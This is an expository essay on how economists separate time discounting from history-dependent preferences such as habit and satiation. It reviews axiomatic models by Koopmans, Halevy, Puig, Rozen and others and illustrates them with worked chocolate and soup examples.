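# Telling time discounting apart from history-dependent preferences in choice models and learned agents

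## How delay and past choices enter a decision

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small reward soon or a larger one later. Economists and psychologists study it in people and animals, but the same questions apply to learned agents, which are artificial systems whose choice behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. In the standard theory, only delay matters, and an outcome counts for less the later it arrives. In other models, what an agent has already chosen and received can also change what it wants next.

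Suppose an agent likes chocolate. On day 0 it can plan to have 100 grams on day 30 or 110 grams on day 31, and it plans to wait for the larger amount. On day 30 the offer is unchanged, but the agent takes the 100 grams. This is a preference reversal, a choice that contradicts the same agent's earlier choice or plan over the same rewards.

Delay could explain the reversal. On day 0 both rewards were a month away, so one more day hardly mattered. On day 30 the smaller reward was immediate, and this agent may give extra weight to immediate rewards. A past choice could also explain it. Suppose a visitor unexpectedly brought chocolate on day 29, the agent ate it, and the next day it had a craving. The agent may then be as patient as before but want chocolate more on day 30. Both explanations fit the reversal, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will choose when it has not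 eaten chocolate beforehand.

### Discounted utility, with and without a history

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model, discounted utility, in 1937. An agent compares streams of outcomes by the sum

U = Σ D(t) u(xₜ), over t = 0, 1, 2, …, T.

Here t counts periods from the moment of choice, so t = 0 is now and T is the last period that matters. The outcome t periods from now is xₜ. The function u gives the value of an outcome in the period it arrives. The discount function D gives the weight the agent puts on an outcome according to its delay, with D(0) = 1. The agent picks the stream of outcomes with the highest U.

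D applies to utility, so the example uses chocolate rather than money. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) quotes Frank Ramsey's 1928 point that anyone who can borrow and lend at interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, whatever her discount function, so her choices over money would reveal the interest rate. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes. In the formula above, D stands for the effect of delay alone.

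The sum also assumes that the value of an outcome in one period does not depend on outcomes in other periods. Economists call this consumption independence. Under this assumption, in an example from Frederick and colleagues, a person's preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Samuelson himself did not believe the assumption, and wrote that the wine he drank yesterday would affect how he traded off wine against milk today.

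To drop the assumption, one gives u a second argument:

U = Σ D(t) u(xₜ, hₜ).

The symbol hₜ is the history at period t, the sequence of choices and outcomes up to that point. At t = 0, the history has already happened. For later periods, it also includes what would happen under the plan, so eating chocolate today changes h₁ and therefore the value of chocolate tomorrow. Past use of an option raises its current value under habit and lowers it under satiation. Many habit models summarize the history as one number, a habit stock z = γx₋₁ + γ²x₋₂ + γ³x₋₃ + …, where x₋₁ is last period's consumption and γ, between 0 and 1, makes older consumption count less. A larger z makes one more unit today more valuable.

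The function u(x, h) can stay the same for the agent's whole life while the ranking it produces changes, because the history h changes. Frederick and colleagues recommend treating habits as a dependence between periods rather than as a utility function that drifts with time. A history-dependent preference is a ranking of the present options that varies with the history when delays and information are held fixed.

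### Three discount functions

An agent chooses between 100 grams of chocolate and 110 grams one day later. Each gram is worth one unit of utility, and we ignore the agent's history for now.

Exponential discounting has D(t) = δᵗ, so each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor δ. With δ = 0.95, the 110 grams tomorrow are worth 104.5 today, more than the 100 grams available now, so the agent waits. If both rewards are moved thirty days further off, their values shrink by the same factor, to about 22.4 for the larger reward and 21.5 for the smaller. The agent still prefers to wait, however far off the two rewards are.

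In hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. A common form is D(t) = 1/(1 + αt). With α = 0.2 and t in days, 110 grams tomorrow are worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7, so the agent takes 100 grams now. If both rewards are thirty days further away, they are worth 100/7, about 14.3, and 110/7.2, about 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. The two values are equal when the smaller reward is five days away, so the agent at first plans to wait but switches to the smaller reward once it is less than five days away.

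Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential discounting with the same extra reduction for every delayed reward: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for t ≥ 1, with β below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of the next, and economists later applied it to individual choices. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, 110 grams tomorrow are worth 83.6 now, so the agent takes 100 grams now. If neither reward is immediate, β cancels, and the agent chooses the 110 grams because 104.5 is more than 100. The discount rate is about 32 per cent between today and tomorrow, and about 5 per cent between consecutive later days.

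Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discount functions lead an agent to carry out its own plans. Seen from day 0, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is D(31)/D(30). On day 30, it is D(1)/D(0). The agent will stick to every plan it could make only if such ratios agree for all pairs of days and all moments of choice, so D(t + 1)/D(t) must be constant, which makes D exponential. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no general reason why anyone should be in it. The result requires his assumption that the discount depends on the distance from the present, not on the calendar date.

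### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Experimenters have often drawn conclusions about D from reversals among answers given on a single day. Suppose a person says today that she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. She has not yet changed her mind about either choice. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers tended to assume she would take the $100 if asked again in 30 days. Her choice then would depend on more than the shape of D. Three questions help separate the properties at issue. In the right-hand column, "p: (x, a) ∼ (y, b)" means that the agent, asked on day p, is indifferent between x on day a and y on day b.

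| Question | Asked on | Options in the example | General form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 0 | 100 g on day 0 or 110 g on day 1 | p: (x, p+a) ∼ (y, p+b) |
| B | day 0 | 100 g on day 30 or 110 g on day 31 | p: (x, q+a) ∼ (y, q+b) |
| C | day 30 | 100 g on day 30 or 110 g on day 31 | q: (x, q+a) ∼ (y, q+b) |

An agent is stationary if it answers A and B alike, meaning that at a single moment of choice, delaying both rewards equally does not change how it ranks them. It is time invariant if it answers A and C alike, meaning that its ranking of rewards at given delays does not depend on when it chooses. It is time consistent if it answers B and C alike, meaning that its ranking of rewards at given calendar dates does not change as those dates approach.

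These are the definitions of Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, an economist who also put such a trio of questions to students. He proved that any two of the properties imply the third. In the notation of the table, and for all rewards, days and delays:

- Stationarity is A ⇔ B, time invariance is A ⇔ C, and time consistency is B ⇔ C.
- From time invariance and time consistency, A ⇔ C ⇔ B, which is stationarity.
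- From stationarity and time invariance, B ⇔ A ⇔ C, which is time consistency.
- From stationarity and time consistency, A ⇔ B ⇔ C, which is time invariance.

Any one of the properties can hold without the other two. Halevy objected that most earlier work assumed time invariance. Under that assumption, an agent is time consistent exactly when it is stationary, so a failure to carry out plans seems to come from the discount function. The quasi-hyperbolic agent is an example. It takes the smaller reward in A, waits in B and takes the smaller reward in C. It is time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) applies the same reasoning to rewards that arrive at a random date.

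If a single dated reward has value D(t)u(x), stationarity requires D to be exponential. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives an approximate version of this result, in which the size of the departures from stationarity limits how far D can be from some exponential function. Neither result applies when past consumption affects the value of the reward, because D(t)u(x) doesn't include past consumption.

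### Consistent without being stationary

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz gives an example of non-stationary preferences that doesn't require unusual discounting. You like a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know that you will have some in nine days. So you prefer wine to no wine today, but no wine to wine in ten days. Delaying both options by ten days reverses your preference, so your preferences are not stationary. On day ten, you will still prefer no wine because you had some the day before, so you will have no reason to change your plan.

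Time invariance fails here, as Halevy's result implies it must. On day 0 the agent chooses to have wine that day, and on day 10 the agent chooses not to. The discounting is the same on both days, and the choice changes because the agent had a glass of wine on day 9. Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger condition than it looks, because a ranking of X on one day against Y on another leaves out what comes before and after. He also disputes Halevy's remark that the paper does not impose separability, the requirement that the ranking of two rewards not depend on what happens in other periods.

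Halevy's proof is sound because it chains equivalences, and the wine drinker is not a counterexample to it. Schwarz's point is about how to apply the result. For an agent with satiation, "the same choice, ten days later" is a different choice unless the surrounding days also match. Schwarz argues that time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity once the ranking covers whole streams of consumption, including past consumption, and time invariance is restated for such streams.

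Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, make the role of the past explicit by attaching a separate ranking of future streams to every possible history. Time invariance then means that, whatever the agent consumes, the ranking is the same before and after. Applying this step by step shows that the ranking is the same after every history, so time invariance in their sense rules out history dependence. The converse fails because a ranking can change with the date even if it does not depend on past consumption.

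A reward's date can matter because of its distance from the present or because of the calendar date itself, and the two affect plans differently. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September, which he might value because the day is near or because it is his birthday. The weight that comes from the birthday does not change as the day approaches. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, gives a seasonal example of someone whose mood follows the daylight. Seen from date t, consumption at date s has weight (cos t + a)/(cos s + a), where a is a constant above 1. The numerator cancels when she compares two future dates, so their relative weight does not depend on when she makes the plan. Her preferences are therefore time consistent, though neither stationary nor time invariant.

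An agent whose preferences are stationary on each date can still abandon its plan if its discount rate changes from one date to the next. Frederick and colleagues describe such an agent, which discounts exponentially on every date. Suppose the chocolate eater's daily discount factor δ is 0.95 on day 0 and 0.85 on day 30. On day 0, it chooses to wait in both A and B. On day 30, 110 grams tomorrow are worth only 93.5 grams today, so it takes the 100. It abandons its plan without any habit or present bias.

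### Habits that the agent foresees

Suppose the craving in the opening example makes chocolate worth 1.2 times as much on the day after the agent has eaten some, and the agent otherwise discounts exponentially with δ = 0.95. If the agent ate chocolate yesterday, 100 grams now are worth 120. If it waits, it goes a day without chocolate and the craving passes, so the 110 grams are worth 104.5. The agent therefore takes the 100 grams. If it ate no chocolate yesterday, 100 grams now are worth 100, so it waits for the 110 grams, which are still worth 104.5.

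The agent reversed its choice because of a history that its plan did not include. Had it known on day 0 about the visitor on day 29 and its own craving, it would have made the same comparison in advance, with both values multiplied by 0.95³⁰. The 100 grams would still have had the higher value, so the agent would have planned to take the smaller amount and then done so.

Two formal treatments show that habit-dependent preferences can be time consistent. *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* models an agent whose utility depends on the gap between what it receives and what it has become used to, and who correctly anticipates how it will get used to things. The agent carries out its plans. It also becomes less impatient as rewards move further off, a pattern that researchers had usually counted as evidence against exponential discounting. Rozen, in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit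 Formation*, derives a family of time-consistent habit models from assumptions about choice. In these models, the influence of past consumption fades geometrically.

Foresight helps the quasi-hyperbolic agent less. On day 0, it may know that it will take the 100 grams on day 30 and still prefer that it didn't. Strotz described two options for such an agent. It can bind itself in advance, or it can choose the best plan that it will actually follow. An agent that foresees its craving needs neither, because it already agrees with the choice it will make.

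Ericson and Laibson call preferences time consistent if what a person now wants to do at a later date, in each possible state, is what she still wants when that date and state arrive. The state covers everything that bears on the choice, such as a twisted ankle. If it includes yesterday's chocolate, an agent that only failed to expect the visitor has consistent preferences, even though its choices are inconsistent. Under Halevy's definition, which does not condition on a state, the same agent is time inconsistent. Whether a reversal counts as inconsistent preferences therefore depends on what the state includes.

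### Changed preferences and changed beliefs

The past also affects choice through what an agent knows. If the agent learns on day 30 that the shop will be closed tomorrow, it takes the 100 grams because it now believes that the 110 grams will not arrive. Its ranking of 100 grams today against 110 tomorrow has not changed. Drouhin defines time consistency "in the absence of any new information" because a perfectly rational agent in a world of random shocks revises its plans all the time.

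Beliefs can also produce choices that look like discounting. Halevy describes a student who does not quite trust the experimenter at first, but who is willing to wait another week once the payment is in front of her. In the chocolate example, suppose the agent has no craving and does not discount, but on day 0 it thinks a promise of later chocolate has an 85 per cent chance of being good. In A it compares 100 now with an expected 93.5 later, so it takes the immediate chocolate, though the amount is smaller. In B both rewards depend on the same promise, so it compares 85 with 93.5 and waits. By day 30 the giver has turned up as promised, so the agent trusts the offer for the next day and waits again in C. Its answers to A and B look like hyperbolic discounting, even though its weight on delay is 1 throughout.

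Past choices also change the available options. Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up, so it consumes less today because of what it consumed last month, even though last month's consumption doesn't affect how it ranks the remaining plans. Neither this nor the closed shop is an example of history-dependent preference, which requires the ranking to differ even when the options, delays and information are the same.

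A change in preference is harder to tell apart from new information when an agent is learning about itself. Someone who tries a new food and asks for it again may have formed a taste for it or discovered one she already had. If she discovered it, convincing her beforehand that she would like the food should have had the same effect as the first mouthful, whereas it could not have given her a taste that comes from eating.

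### Four kinds of agent

Both exponential and non-exponential discounting can occur with or without history dependence. The table shows how four agents choose between 100 grams of chocolate and 110 grams a day later. The exponential agents have δ = 0.95, and the quasi-hyperbolic agents have the same δ and β = 0.8. The habit is the craving that multiplies the value of chocolate by 1.2 on the day after eating some. The agents know their own habits, and when they plan on day 0 for days 30 and 31, they take into account any chocolate they expect on day 29.

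| Agent | Choice today, no chocolate yesterday | Choice today, chocolate yesterday | Plan, none expected on day 29 | Plan, some expected on day 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no habit | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, no habit | takes 100 g | takes 100 g | waits | waits |
| Exponential, habit | waits | takes 100 g | waits | takes 100 g |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, habit | takes 100 g | takes 100 g | waits | takes 100 g |

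The agent in the opening example did not expect to eat chocolate on day 29 when it made its plan, but it had eaten some that day before it chose on day 30. Every agent in the table except the exponential one without a habit would have planned and chosen the same way. An observer could distinguish the quasi-hyperbolic agent without a habit from the exponential agent with one by seeing a choice made the day after eating no chocolate. The two quasi-hyperbolic agents differ only in the last column, so an observer could not tell them apart without seeing a plan that includes the day-29 chocolate.

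## Axioms that separate discounting from the effect of past choices

An observer has to infer D and u from an agent's choices. Economists connect choices to D and u with representation theorems. Such a theorem lists conditions on choices, called axioms, and proves that an agent satisfies all of them exactly when some formula of a given form reproduces its choices. If one axiom concerns delay and another concerns the past, the observer can use a choice that violates only one of them to identify which part of the formula is wrong.

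### Koopmans's postulates

Tjalling Koopmans gave discounted utility its axioms in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He showed that a few simple postulates about how an agent ranks infinite consumption streams imply, for broad classes of streams, impatience, the long-assumed preference for early satisfaction. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) restated his conditions in a simpler form in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*.

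Let a, b, c and d be outcomes in a single period, and let x and y be whole streams. The stream ax gives outcome a now and then continues with x, one period later than x would otherwise begin. The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". Three conditions do most of the work:

- Separability of later periods: ax ≽ ay exactly when bx ≽ by.
- Stationarity: for one fixed first outcome a, ax ≽ ay exactly when x ≽ y.
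- Initial-tradeoff independence: abx ≽ cdx exactly when aby ≽ cdy.

Separability of later periods rules out history dependence. It requires that the first outcome, which is already in the past when x or y begins, not affect how the agent ranks x against y. Initial-tradeoff independence is the reverse condition, requiring that later outcomes not affect how the agent trades off today against tomorrow.

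Stationarity implies exponential discounting. Suppose an agent ranks streams by the sum Σ D(t)u(xₜ). Adding the same first outcome to every stream delays the original outcomes by one period, so their weights change from D(t) to D(t + 1). Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same, which is possible only if the new weights are a constant multiple of the old ones. Hence D(t + 1) = δD(t), and D(t) = δᵗ. Strotz found the same constant ratio.

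Two of the chocolate eaters show how an agent can satisfy some of the conditions without satisfying others. Let x be 100 grams of chocolate on the first day and y be 110 grams on the second, and suppose neither agent has eaten any recently.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent without a habit prefers x to y, by 100 to 83.6. If both options begin with an extra day without chocolate, it prefers y, by 79.4 to 76. If the extra day includes chocolate, both totals rise by the same amount, so the agent still prefers y. The agent therefore violates stationarity but satisfies separability.

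The exponential agent with a craving prefers y, by 104.5 to 100. If a day without chocolate comes first, it still prefers y, by 99.3 to 95. If a day with chocolate comes first, the craving raises the value of x to 114, so the agent switches to x. The agent satisfies stationarity when the fixed first outcome is "no chocolate" but violates separability.

The craving also breaks initial-tradeoff independence. If nothing follows, this agent prefers 100 grams of chocolate today, with a value of 100, to 100 grams tomorrow, with a value of 95. If it will also get 100 grams the day after tomorrow, it prefers to get the first 100 grams tomorrow, because it will then enjoy the later chocolate more. The total value is 203.3 if it gets the first 100 grams tomorrow and 190.3 if it gets them today.

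Bleichrodt and colleagues combine separability and stationarity into one axiom, which requires that ax ≽ ay exactly when x ≽ y for every first outcome a. An agent's preferences satisfy this axiom, initial-tradeoff independence and some technical conditions exactly when the agent maximizes exponentially discounted utility, and the discount factor is then unique. The technical conditions fix a flaw in Koopmans's original analysis, which unintentionally implied that utility is bounded. One of these conditions is that a sufficiently remote future has little influence on preference.

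The merged axiom is compact, but both chocolate eaters violate it, so a violation does not distinguish them. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model and note that violations led researchers to propose hyperbolic discounting. Before inferring hyperbolic discounting from a violation, an observer should hold the common outcome fixed, and vary it in a separate test to check separability.

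### Values that fall with use and recover with rest

Koopmans's axioms can reveal that the past matters, but they do not describe an agent for whom it does. The economist David Puig axiomatized such an agent for satiation. Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, calls the result the history-discounted utility model. In each period the agent receives one item from a finite menu, or nothing, together with a sum of money m. The items are familiar, so the agent learns nothing from trying them. It ranks streams by

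U = Σ δᵗ [u(xₜ, hₜ) + v(mₜ)].

The value u of an item depends on the history. The value v of money does not.

Each item starts at an intrinsic value. Consuming the item multiplies its value for the next period by a satiation parameter λ, between 0 and 1. Each period without consumption divides the value by a recovery parameter ρ, also between 0 and 1, but the value never rises above the intrinsic value. A smaller ρ means a faster recovery. Puig writes the recovery parameter as β, but we use ρ because β already stands for present bias.

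Puig's first example has two items, here called soup and salad, with intrinsic values of 10 and 6 and λ = ρ = 0.8 for both. Suppose the agent takes soup twice, then nothing, then salad.

| Period | Value of soup | Value of salad | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | soup |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | soup |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6 | nothing |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | salad |
| 4 | 10 | 4.8 | |

Each helping of soup reduces its value by a fifth. A period of rest divides the value by 0.8, which undoes one helping. The salad stays at 6 until the agent eats it, because its value cannot recover beyond its intrinsic value.

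Earlier models of variety seeking usually tied λ and ρ together. Puig leaves them separate because people may tire of oysters quickly and regain the taste slowly, while the reverse holds for chocolate.

### Preferences after a given history

The axioms have to describe these changing values through choices alone. Puig uses the agent's ranking of complete streams to define a ranking after each history h. For example, suppose two streams both begin with h. In the next period, one offers soup and some money, and the other salad and some money. After that, both offer no food and identical amounts of money. If the agent prefers the first stream, then by definition it prefers the soup and its accompanying money to the salad and its accompanying money after h.

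This construction removes delay from the comparison because the two streams differ in only one period, so the same discount weight applies to both and cancels, whatever the discount function. It also removes planning, because no food follows and the agent has no reason to choose salad in order to enjoy soup more later.

However, Puig's agent ranks all of these streams in advance, so it only imagines the histories. Suppose an agent doesn't foresee satiation. It will value a third soup at 10 when it plans, but at 6.4 once it has eaten two. An observer who asks only about plans will conclude that λ = 1. The observer has to ask again after the agent has eaten the soup to find the actual satiation.

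The next step puts a price on an item after a given history. Let c be the sum that makes the agent indifferent between having the item and having nothing plus c. In the formula,

v(m + c) − v(m) = u(x, h).

If one unit of money is always worth one unit of utility, the payments for soup in the five periods above are 10, 8, 6.4, 8 and 10. Puig proves that such a payment exists and is unique. The proof assumes that every item is better than nothing after every history and that some sum of money is better than any item. Further axioms ensure that the value of money does not depend on which item comes with it and that the agent evaluates gambles by expected utility.

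The satiation axiom requires that the payment for giving up an item not rise after the agent consumes it, and that the rate of decline be constant. Puig expresses the second requirement with lotteries. If soup on one occasion is worth as much as an 80 per cent chance of soup on another before a helping, the same must hold after a helping on each occasion. In the example, soup is worth 8 and 10 on the two occasions before the helping, and 6.4 and 8 after it.

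The recovery axiom is the counterpart for periods without the item. The payment must not fall during a rest, and it must never exceed what the agent would have required with no history. The rate of recovery must be constant until recovery is complete.

### Turning a stream into payments

Every comparison so far concerns a single period. To bring in discounting, Puig takes a stream of items and replaces each item with the payment for giving it up, calculated using the history the original stream would have produced. Under his indifference axiom, the agent is indifferent between the original stream and the stream of payments.

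Suppose the agent has soup in periods 0 and 1, and δ = 0.9. The payments are 10 now and 8 next period, so the stream is worth

10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2.

The second payment is 8 because the agent would have eaten soup in period 0, even though an agent that accepts the payments never eats soup. Soup followed by salad is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4, and salad followed by soup is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15, so the agent prefers soup twice.

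A stream of payments contains no food and so has no history effects, which lets Puig impose the usual discounting axioms on payments alone. Money in different periods must be separable, and the agent must prefer to receive the larger of two payments first. Under his version of stationarity, when payment streams share one payment, the agent must rank them the same way whether the shared payment comes before the others or after them. The main theorem is that an agent satisfies all ten axioms exactly when it maximizes the formula above.

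The value of 17.2 alone does not identify the discount factor, because an agent that never tires of soup but has δ = 0.72 also values soup in both periods at 10 + 0.72 × 10 = 17.2. Choices over money distinguish the two agents, because Puig's agent is indifferent between 9 now and 10 next period, while the more impatient agent would accept as little as 7.2 now instead of the 10.

Indifference is the most demanding of the history axioms because it excludes a form of dependence that the others allow. In Puig's model, an item's value can depend on past consumption but not directly on future consumption. Suppose an agent enjoys today's soup less because it knows it will have soup again tomorrow, so today's soup is worth 7 rather than 10. The payment for today's soup is still 10, because Puig defines it with no food to follow. The payments are worth 17.2, but the meals are worth only 7 + 7.2 =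 14.2, which violates Indifference.

### Measuring the parameters

Puig also describes how an observer could measure each parameter from choices. The procedure starts with v, because every later step uses v to convert payments into utility.

1. To find v, offer the agent a sure sum or a gamble between zero and a large sum M. Raise the chance of M when the agent takes the sure sum, and lower it when the agent takes the gamble, until the agent is indifferent. With v(0) = 0 and v(M) = 1, that chance is the utility of the sure sum. Repeat this for other sums and interpolate between them.
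2. To find δ, offer no food. If the agent is indifferent between m now and m′ next period, then δ = v(m)/v(m′).
3. To find the intrinsic value of soup, find the payment that replaces soup when the agent has no history.
4. To find λ, find the payment that replaces a second soup straight after the first, and divide its utility by the utility of the payment in step 3.
5. To find ρ, measure the utility of the payment before and after a rest, and divide the first by the second.

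An observer who skips the first step will get the other numbers wrong. Suppose v(m) = √m, the agent has no other money, the soup's intrinsic value is 10, λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. The agent then needs a payment of 100 in place of the first soup and 64 in place of the second, and is indifferent between 81 now and 100 next period. Ratios of the raw sums would give λ = 0.64 and δ = 0.81.

The last step works only if the item is still below its intrinsic value after the rest. If ρ were 0.5, soup worth 6.4 would recover to 10 in one period and stop there, giving a ratio of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.5. The observer would have to serve four soups first, so that the value falls to about 4.1 and then recovers to about 8.2.

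### Why the separation needs money

The method depends on a good whose value does not change with the history, which in this model is money. Without such a good, the observer has to measure how delay affects the value of something like soup, and the measured discount factor then depends on recent meals.

Suppose the agent has just eaten two soups and can have a third now or wait one period. The soup is worth 6.4 now and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 next period, because the agent partly recovers while it waits. An observer who ignores satiation would calculate a discount factor of 7.2/6.4 = 1.125, as if the agent preferred delay. If the agent were fully recovered, the same calculation would give 9/10 = 0.9.

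The indifference axiom also fails if the payments satiate the agent. Suppose the observer pays with a food whose value falls by a fifth after each payment. The payments of 10 and 8 are together worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 15.76, although each would match the value of its soup if paid alone. The stream of payments no longer has the same value as the stream of soup, and the discounting axioms would apply to payments whose value also depends on earlier payments.

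Money meets the requirement only if the agent benefits from each payment in the period when it arrives, and if the value of money does not depend on what the agent has eaten. If the agent can borrow and save, Ramsey's argument applies, and the measured δ reflects the interest rate. An observer can check the second condition by feeding the agent different meals and, after each one, asking it to choose between money now and money later. Puig's axioms require the same choices after every meal, so an agent that grows more impatient for money when hungry violates them.

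Puig notes that another continuous attribute, such as quality or nutritional level, could replace money. Any replacement would have to pass the same check, and nutrition seems a poor substitute because a large meal today may well reduce the value of the next one.

### Changing one part of the model

A researcher can replace the history axioms or the discounting axioms without changing the other set, because the two sets concern different comparisons. Puig suggests quasi-hyperbolic axioms for agents with present bias and adopts the approach of Bleichrodt and colleagues for an infinite horizon.

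Changing the history axioms matters more for the examples so far. The chocolate eater with a craving would require a larger payment after eating chocolate, which the satiation axiom forbids. Schwarz's wine drinker, who prefers no wine the day after a glass, violates the assumption that every item remains better than nothing. Puig covers the second case by adding an option that is always worst, a non-lethal poison, and measuring all payments against it, so that having nothing can be better than having the item. In his example, the item is worth 10, nothing is worth 4, and λ = ρ = 0.5. After two helpings the item is worth 2.5, so the agent would rather have nothing, but after one helping and a rest the item is worth 10 again. With λ = 0.3, the agent would prefer no wine the day after one glass.

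In another variant, the agent has a horizon of k periods and is indifferent to everything beyond it. As Puig states it, this condition conflicts with his axiom that more money is better in every period, so that axiom can apply only within the horizon.

A forward-looking agent may take nothing, which might look like patience or a dislike of the menu. In another of Puig's examples, three items have intrinsic values 5, 4 and 3, with λ = 0.42, ρ = 0.75 and δ = 0.95. Under the best plan over nine periods, the agent takes the three items in order and then takes nothing in the fourth period so that all three can recover. In the basic model, an agent that considers only the current period always takes an item, because every item on the menu still has some value.

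If a seller can reset prices every period, a buyer's purchases may carry no information about δ. Puig shows that such a seller can lead a buyer through any sequence of items, however patient the buyer is. The seller prices the intended item just below its current value and all the others just above theirs, so the buyer gains nothing by deviating, now or later. An observer could still learn the current values from these prices.

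### Compensating a habit with more of the same good

Rozen also uses compensation, but she compensates the agent for a habit with more of the good that formed it. Each extra amount adds to the habit, so a single one is not enough. The agent needs a stream of extra amounts that weans it from the habit.

If utility depends on the gap between current consumption and a habit stock, z = γx₋₁ + γ²x₋₂ + …, extra consumption can offset the effect of a habit. Suppose γ = 0.25, and compare an agent that ate 100 grams of chocolate yesterday with one that has never eaten any. The first agent has a habit stock of 25, so it gets an extra 25 grams today. Tomorrow the original habit and the extra chocolate together add 0.25 × (25 + 25) = 12.5 to its stock, so it gets an extra 12.5 grams, then 6.25 the day after, and so on. With this extra stream, the gap between consumption and habit is the same for both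 agents in every period under any given plan, so they rank all plans alike.

With γ = 0.5, the initial stock is 50, and the agent needs an extra 50 grams every day forever. These two cases illustrate Rozen's distinction between habits that respond to weaning and habits that persist. Under this formula, the agent would need ever larger amounts if γ were above 0.5.

Weaning removes the effect of what the agent ate before the experiment, but the plans on offer still create new habits, so an observer has to compensate for those too in order to isolate discounting. Rozen's *Supplement to “Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation”* (2010) does this in a proof by adding to each period's amount the habit that the history so far has created. For an agent with no initial habit and γ = 0.25, 100 grams today is followed by 25 grams tomorrow, 12.5 the day after, and so on. The alternative is 110 grams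 tomorrow, followed by 27.5, 13.75, and so on. In each stream, the agent eats more than its habit on only one day, by 100 grams today or 110 grams tomorrow. If utility is proportional to this excess, an agent with δ = 0.95 values the streams at 100 and 104.5 and chooses to wait.

Rozen calls one of the underlying ideas compensated separability. Her approach shows that discounting can be separated from the effect of past choices without a good that is free of history effects. However, it requires more structure in the habit, since the extra amounts must offset it exactly and the same amounts must work for every plan. The good must also be divisible. An observer can add 12.5 grams of chocolate to a plan, but not an eighth of a restaurant visit. Puig developed his model for such indivisible options.

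### Ranking options by how often the agent has chosen them

A more recent set of axioms describes history dependence in detail but leaves discounting out. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026), in *History-dependent Preferences*, study an agent that ranks pairs of an option and a history, such as soup after history g against salad after history h. Three independence axioms reduce the history to a single number for each option:

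- Repeating the entire history leaves the value of the option unchanged.
- Rearranging the history leaves it unchanged.
- Replacing one other option in the history with another leaves it unchanged.

The value of soup can then depend only on f, the share of past choices that were soup. Further axioms determine how the value changes with f. Under "taste for variety", adding one more soup to the history never makes soup more attractive, and under "familiarity" it never makes soup less attractive. A separate concavity axiom allows the value to rise at first and then fall, as when a listener comes to like a song and later tires of it.

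The main theorem concerns the formula v = (1 − f)u, where u is the option's intrinsic value. The axiom most responsible for this formula is consistency. For histories g and h of equal length, it requires that soup after g is at least as good as salad after h if and only if the same is true after one more soup is added to g and one more salad to h. The formula has this property because adding one more helping of an option to a history of length ℓ multiplies that option's 1 − f by ℓ/(ℓ + 1). This factor is the same for both options, so their relative value does not change.

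This agent behaves differently from Puig's. With the same intrinsic values of 10 for soup and 6 for salad, and a history of soup, soup, salad, it values soup at 10 × 1/3, about 3.3, and salad at 6 × 2/3 = 4, so it takes the salad. In Puig's model with λ = ρ = 0.8, soup is worth 8 and salad 4.8, so the agent takes the soup. If the history is salad, soup, soup instead, the frequency values stay the same, but Puig's agent values soup at only 6.4 because it has had no break from soup.

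An agent with limited memory can satisfy the three independence axioms only if its history has no effect. Suppose only its last K choices matter. Under the axioms, we can repeat any history that contains soup until it has K soups, then move them all to the end, without changing any value. The same is true for salad. All histories must therefore be equivalent, so each option has a fixed value.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, introduced the more general form (1 − sf)u, where s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly repetition reduces value. They also studied an agent that discounts future payoffs and gives older choices less weight than recent ones. Dolgopolov and colleagues axiomatize the general form, but only for the immediate value of a choice. They say that axiomatizing a model with both discounted future payoffs and discounted past frequencies is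 an open problem.

Agents with quite different discount functions could therefore satisfy all of these axioms. The axioms are also hard to test in practice. An agent has only one history at a time, so an observer cannot tell from an ordinary choice whether it prefers soup after g to salad after h. The observer needs a common measure, such as the payment the agent would require to give up each option after the corresponding history.

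### Choices that would refute each set of axioms

The table lists observations that would contradict the main axioms. "Payment" means the sum that would compensate the agent for giving up an item, converted into utility.

| Axiom | Observation that would refute it | What the observer can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmans: separability of later periods | The ranking of two later streams changes with the first outcome | Discounted utility without history, whatever the shape of D |
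| Koopmans: stationarity with a fixed first outcome | The ranking changes when the same outcome comes before both streams | Exponential discounting, if the independence conditions hold |
| Puig: satiation | The payment for soup rises after the agent eats soup, or falls by 20 per cent after one helping and 50 per cent after the next | Satiation at a constant rate |
| Puig: recovery | The payment falls during a rest, or rises above its level before any soup | Recovery towards a fixed intrinsic value |
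| Puig: indifference | The agent strictly prefers the meals to the payments, or the payments to the meals | The assumption that the value of each meal depends only on the past |
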